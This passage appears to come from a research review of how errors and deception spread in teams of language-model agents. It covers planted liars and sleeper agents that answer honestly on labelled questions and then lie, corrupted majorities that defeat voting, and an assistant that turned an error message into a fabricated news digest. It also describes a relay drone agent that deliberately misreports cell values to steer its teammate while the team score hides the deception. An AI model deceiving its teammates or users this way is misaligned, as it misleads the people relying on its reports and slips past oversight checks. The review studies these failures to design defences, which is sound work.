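On the first two tests, the detailed version was more accurate with liars than without them. A liar's habits carry over between questions in the medical test because the options are always "yes", "no" and "maybe", whereas the letters in the general knowledge test mean something different each time. An ordinary statistical classifier that used the same record did better on that test, with 81.3% against one liar and 74.3% against two. The protection therefore comes largely from the labelled record rather than from one particular formula.

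Discussion usually helped the liars. On the two-option claims with two liars, the simple version was right 93.3% of the time when it used only the agents' first answers, but about 73% of the time when it used the whole discussion. Using the later rounds lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons, because honest agents sometimes gave in to the liars.

The known answers are essential when liars are in the majority. Stan and Napoletano tested an older method that estimates reliability only from how often agents agree. With two liars, it answered 17.8% of the two-option claims correctly, because it treated the liars as the reliable agents.

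### Liars that change their behaviour

Stan and Napoletano measured how the method fails against agents that take turns lying and against sleepers, the two cases they warn of. In one simulation, the program picked two agents at random to corrupt on each question. When it altered all of their moves, the simple version was right only 30.4% of the time. Every agent's record was equally bad, so comparing each agent with the team's average could not identify the corrupted ones. The detailed version, which does not use this comparison, recovered from 55.4% accuracy at an error rate of 0.4 to 81.1% at a rate of 1.0.

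Sleepers did more damage because the method had already rated them as reliable. When two agents answered all the labelled questions honestly and lied afterwards, the simple version was right about 17% of the time, compared with 37% for a majority vote.

Fresh labelled questions can limit this damage. Accuracy rose to 45% when the liars had already started lying on 20% of the questions used to set the weights, and to 56% when they had done so on 30%. At 20%, the estimates had also changed enough to raise an alarm, by more than twice the normal variation between samples, but at 10% the change was barely distinguishable from chance.

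Stan and Napoletano also set the weights on one kind of error and tested them on another. In one set of questions, a program inserted random wrong answers for two agents, and in the other, two live liars chose their own false answers. The detailed version was right on 84.2% of the medical questions when it learned from live liars and was tested on them. When the two kinds of error differed, it was right on 52.8% to 57.8% across the medical and general knowledge tests, and the simple version was right on 53.1% to 70.8%.

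This is close to a direct comparison of random errors and deception. It shows that a defence fitted to one can lose its advantage against the other. But it does not isolate the effect of which wrong answer is given, because only the live liars could change what the honest agents said.

### When most of the team is corrupted

A team without a labelled record has no such way to overrule a corrupted majority. Suppose three of five agents answer A and two answer B. Two agents are corrupted if A is right, and three if B is right. A rule that uses only the answers cannot distinguish these cases. If it favours A, it will usually be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

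*The Consensus Trap* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that no rule that treats all agents and all answers alike can be right more than half the time against every corrupted minority and also at least half the time against a bare corrupted majority. Bayesian Dialectical Argumentation avoids this limit because it treats agents differently from one another.

In their experiments, each corrupted agent received a private line that favoured the same wrong answer. The milder wording expressed confidence in that answer, while the forceful wording ordered the agent to choose it. Neither told the agent to mislead its teammates. The milder wording is closer to the false passages in Becker and colleagues' experiments than to the instructions given to a planted liar.

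Liu and colleagues also tested a defence in which agents write an answer together. The agents take turns adding up to 100 tokens to one shared answer, so an honest agent can correct the reasoning before it reaches a conclusion. The team writes five such answers and takes a vote among them. These are the results for five Llama-3.3-70B agents on school mathematics with the milder wording:

| Corrupted agents | Vote on separate answers | Vote on shared answers |
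|---|---|---|
| One | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| Two | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Three | 19.4% | 87.6% |
| Four | 8.0% | 66.2% |

The ordinary vote's accuracy fell sharply once corrupted agents formed a majority. Other models followed the hint less often and lost less accuracy. With three corrupted Llama-4-Scout agents, the vote was still right 80.5% of the time.

Collecting more votes can make a corrupted majority more harmful. With the forceful wording and three of five Llama-4-Scout agents corrupted, a single answer drawn from the team was right 45.9% of the time, averaged over six tests, and a vote among 40 answers was right 27.0% of the time. Condorcet's theorem implies that adding votes lowers accuracy when each answer is more likely to be wrong than right. On the one test where most single answers were right, the larger vote raised accuracy from 73.1% to 82.3%. On school mathematics, it lowered accuracy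 from 41.6% to 8.4%. With the milder wording, most single answers were right, and the larger vote raised average accuracy by 1.9 points.

With the milder wording, writing together raised accuracy by an average of 25.1 points when the majority was corrupted and made almost no difference when the minority was. With the forceful wording, it raised accuracy by 29.3 points when three agents were corrupted but lowered it by 10.8 points when two were, averaged over five models and six tests. A corrupted minority can easily be outvoted, but it can still add text to every shared answer.

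The defence works only if the honest agents' turns help more than the corrupted agents' turns hurt. Liu and colleagues tested this on 32 questions with the milder wording, using an uncorrupted copy of the model to measure how strongly the shared text favoured the right answer over the planted one after each turn. In complete rounds, an honest turn raised the log-odds by 0.35 on average and a corrupted turn lowered them by 0.05, so two honest turns outweighed three corrupted ones.

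The corrupted agents evidently did little to undo their teammates' corrections. A planted liar told to undo them might try much harder, but Liu and colleagues did not test one. They also did not test random errors, which might do less harm because they would tend to scatter the wrong votes.

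## Errors and deception that nobody injected

In the experiments so far, researchers introduced the errors and lies themselves. Teams also fail when nobody interferes. Studies of such failures can test whether injected errors and planted lies are good models of what teams do by themselves.

### Agents that are wrong together

*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) measures how often several agents make the same mistake. The agents play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on hints about colour and rank. In this version, each of the four players has a hidden convention for what hints mean. Under convention A, a colour hint means "play the newest of these cards" and a rank hint means "keep these cards". Convention B reverses the two meanings. A player that misjudges a teammate's convention can cause that teammate to play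 the wrong card.

Five models read the record of the first two rounds of 250 games and named every player's convention. Each model answered four times per game, and no answer influenced another. Since each player has three teammates, Beaumaster and Schrater calculated how often three answers about the same player were all wrong:

| Who answered | Accuracy | All three wrong | If errors were independent | All three wrong, relative to shared difficulty |
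|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.1% | 17.8% | 5.0% | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.7% | 15.7% | 3.4% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.7% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 1.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.4% | 16.2% | 0.9% | 1.66 |
| A mix of the four Claude models | 74.5% | 12.2% | 1.7% | 1.02 |

When three copies of a single model answered, all three were wrong 3.5 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Most of this excess arises because some players are hard for every agent to read. Suppose an agent never misreads half of the players and misreads the other half 40% of the time. Its overall error rate is 20%, so if errors were independent, three such agents would all misread a player 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But they all misread a hard player 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time, which is 3.2% across all players, or four times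 the independent rate.

To estimate this effect, Beaumaster and Schrater fitted a statistical model in which only the player's difficulty and the language model's accuracy affect the chance of an error. It predicted that shared difficulty alone would make joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as if errors were independent. The last column of the table compares actual joint errors with this prediction. GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5 show no excess, but copies of Opus 5.5 were all wrong together 1.66 times as often as predicted. The more accurate models therefore had more model-specific weaknesses, beyond what shared difficulty explains.

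About a quarter of the players had received no hint, so the record contained no evidence of their convention. For these players, the models mostly answered "A", the convention listed first in the prompt. This shared guess contributes to the joint errors, but the pattern is even stronger among players that had received a hint. For them, the error rate fell from 32% with GPT-5.4-mini to 11% with Opus 5.5, while the chance that all three answers were wrong fell only from 16% to 9%. If the errors had been independent, that chance would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. Longer reasoning did not make Opus 5.5 more accurate on these players, even at its highest effort setting, where it used 13 times as many tokens.

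### What mixing models removes

In the mixed teams, each of a player's three teammates ran on a different Claude model. Mixing removed almost all of the excess specific to one model. For players that had received a hint, all three answers were wrong 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for three copies of Opus 5.5, even though the mixed team's members were less accurate on average.

The same players were hard for different models, so across all players, even the mixed team's answers were all wrong together about seven times as often as they would have been if the errors were independent. Adding another model would not supply the missing evidence. In simulated games, a statistical program did better in all 30 conditions tested when it withheld risky hints from players whose convention it had not yet worked out.

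All the agents in Hanabi read the same record. Similarly, Yu and colleagues gave every agent in their experiments the same faulty input. The Hanabi record was accurate, however, and agents were misled only by its ambiguity.

Beaumaster and Schrater also looked at a forecasting tournament, where they could separate the effects of shared information from those of shared methods. Forecasters on the same team, who saw each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training were not wrong together more often. Teams may not have formed at random, so seeing each other's forecasts may not be the cause.

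Shared errors can hurt or help a team, depending on how many of its agents must be right. Suppose two agents are each wrong on 20% of tasks. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of tasks and at least one is wrong on 36%. If they are always wrong on the same tasks, both figures are 20%. Shared errors therefore hurt a team that fails only when both agents are wrong, but help a chain that needs both to be right.

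The Hanabi results expose a weakness in the usual way of injecting random errors. AutoInject's errors fall on easy tasks as often as on hard ones, and on easy tasks a teammate usually knows the right answer. Natural errors occur mostly on tasks that teammates also get wrong, so injection experiments probably overestimate how often teammates can repair each other's mistakes. In a vote, natural errors can act more like coordinated lies. The Hanabi agents had only two conventions to choose from, so those that were wrong about a player all gave the same wrong answer.

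The agents in this experiment never talked to each other, so the results don't show whether discussion would have corrected their errors or reinforced them. The figures also come from one game and essentially one prompt, although the joint errors persisted when Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the definitions of the two conventions.

### An error message that became a news story

Natural errors can also change form as they pass through a system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its user through messaging apps. In every case, the automated checks showed nothing wrong while the failure was under way, for periods ranging from 13 hours to 60 days. Most failures were ordinary software or operating faults, such as a finished job that nobody had added to the schedule,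 but in four the user received fabricated content.

One fabrication began in a nightly job that looks for themes in about 290 saved notes:

1. A malformed character in a note cut off a request to a language model.
2. The server rejected the request and returned the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function wrote this message to the channel that carried results, so the program stored error messages where it should have stored findings from the notes.
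4. A language model that had to find themes in the stored material wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and there was no such crisis.
5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

The fault started as a syntactic error and became a well-formed false story. Injection experiments usually test these two kinds of error separately, so they miss cases where one turns into the other. Nobody chose the story to mislead the user, so it was a random error, but to the user it would have looked the same as planted misinformation. The most important repair was a single code change that sent log messages to a separate channel.

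True information caused another fabrication. A model writing an evening digest received a list of research papers relevant to the user's project. It inferred that the project must have been released publicly, announced the release and invented a source for it. A reviewer checking the list would have found no false statements in it.

A record of one system can show that a mechanism occurs in practice, but not how common it is elsewhere. Wu had the logs and code needed to trace each failure step by step, but included only failures that the automated checks missed and somebody later discovered. This largely explains why software tests found almost none of them. A person reading the output found about 70%, but may have been unusually attentive. Wu and Claude, which helped build and run the system, classified the failures without independent reviewers.

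Wu also found that the system's regular audit would not have fully caught any of the first 15 failures in advance. Twelve of them were caused by kinds of problems that no check had been designed to find. Injection experiments have a similar limit, because researchers inject only the kinds of error they have thought of.

### Missing information is more common than false information

Estimating how often each kind of failure occurs requires many runs of several systems. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, built a set of tools for running and recording agent teams. They compared three team designs using six Gemini and GPT models from 2025 or earlier, and classified the failures:

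| Failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missing or underspecified output | 47.6% |
| Wrong fact or entity | 27.7% |
| Empty answer | 16.0% |
| Software exception | 6.4% |
| Timeout | 1.9% |
| Other | 0.5% |

Ma and colleagues call the first two kinds silent, because the team delivers an answer with no sign of a fault. Together they make up about 75% of failures. Only the second kind resembles the plausible false statements that AutoInject inserts, and it accounts for little more than a quarter.

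Omissions were also common in a chain of three agents that turned a technical product report into an advertisement. Only the first agent saw the report. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues ran the chain 15 times and counted 61 departures from the report: 32 omissions, 24 exaggerations, three misrepresentations and two fabrications. Some of the exaggeration may come from the task, since advertisements tend to exaggerate.

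Experiments that insert false statements therefore leave out a very common natural failure, in which information goes missing. Zhou and colleagues came closer to reproducing this when they dropped messages and removed fields. A missing detail may also be harder for a teammate to notice than a false one, because there is no statement to question.

The shares in MAESTRO depend on the choice of models. GPT-4o-mini tended to give complete but wrong answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing when it was uncertain. The shares also depend on the judge model. When one team of agents replied that its tools could not answer the question, one judge classified the reply as an empty answer and another classified it as a wrong fact.

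These figures describe the team's final output, so they do not show which agent made the error or whether a teammate could have repaired it. Some teams failed even after an agent sent a correct message. In one team design, an agent repeatedly found the right answer, but the agent reviewing its progress kept rejecting the answer until time ran out.

### A relay that misreports values

None of these natural errors involved an agent with a reason to mislead. In another experiment by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, an agent could gain from a false report, although nobody told it to lie. Two simulated drones explored a grid whose cells were worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round, a coordinator sent four target cells and their true values to the first drone, which had to relay them to the second. The second drone, which had no other source of information, chose a cell, and the first drone then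 chose from the rest.

Each drone scored the true value of the cell it explored, and the team's score was the sum of the two. Both drones had instructions to maximize the team's score first and their own score second. These are the values from the first round of one run:

| Cell | True value | Value reported to the second drone | Explored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 2 | 0 | First drone |
| (0,2) | 1 | 2 | Second drone |
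| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| (0,1) | −1 | −1 | Neither |

If the first drone had reported the true values, the second would presumably have taken the cell worth 2 and left the first with the cell worth 1. The false report reversed this, but the team still scored 3, the highest possible. The same thing happened in all four rounds of this run, so the first drone scored 8 points to the second's 4, which served its secondary goal without hurting its primary one.

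Huang, Jiang and colleagues ran the four-round game eight times. The first drone misreported values in every run, and 72 of its 128 reports (56%) were false. The share ranged from 37.5% to 75% between runs. The drone most often changed a 2 to a 1 or a 1 to a 2. Some changes were larger. In the run described above, two of the eight false reports lowered a 2 to 0 or −1.

Swapping a 1 and a 2 is the smallest change to the payoffs that makes the second-best cell look like the best one. This is a simpler explanation for the small changes than the researchers' suggestion that small changes kept the reports credible. The second drone could not check any value before choosing, so it might have believed larger changes too.

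These reports were targeted falsehoods, since they steered the second drone to a particular worse choice. Their sender was not a planted liar, because nobody had instructed it to mislead, but it was not clearly making honest mistakes either. Unlike most planted liars, it left the team's result intact, at least in the run described. A test that measured only the team's score would have missed the deception in that run.

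The pattern of false reports in that run suggests they were deliberate. All eight either raised the value of a cell worth 1 or lowered the value of a cell worth 2, which is what the first drone needed. But in the run with the most false reports, 12 of the 16 values were wrong. Swapping the best two cells in each round takes only eight false values, so some of the others may have been mistakes.

The first drone has a private goal in every version of the experiment, so the results cannot show how many of the false reports the incentive to lie caused. Removing that goal, or letting the first drone choose first, would remove the incentive. Any remaining false reports would probably be honest mistakes.

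The setting also made deception unusually easy. The first drone controlled the only channel to the second and chose last, so it could profit from misleading its teammate. The coordinator knew the true values, and a direct message from it to the second drone would have removed this opportunity. The 56% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often agents deceive each other in ordinary teams.
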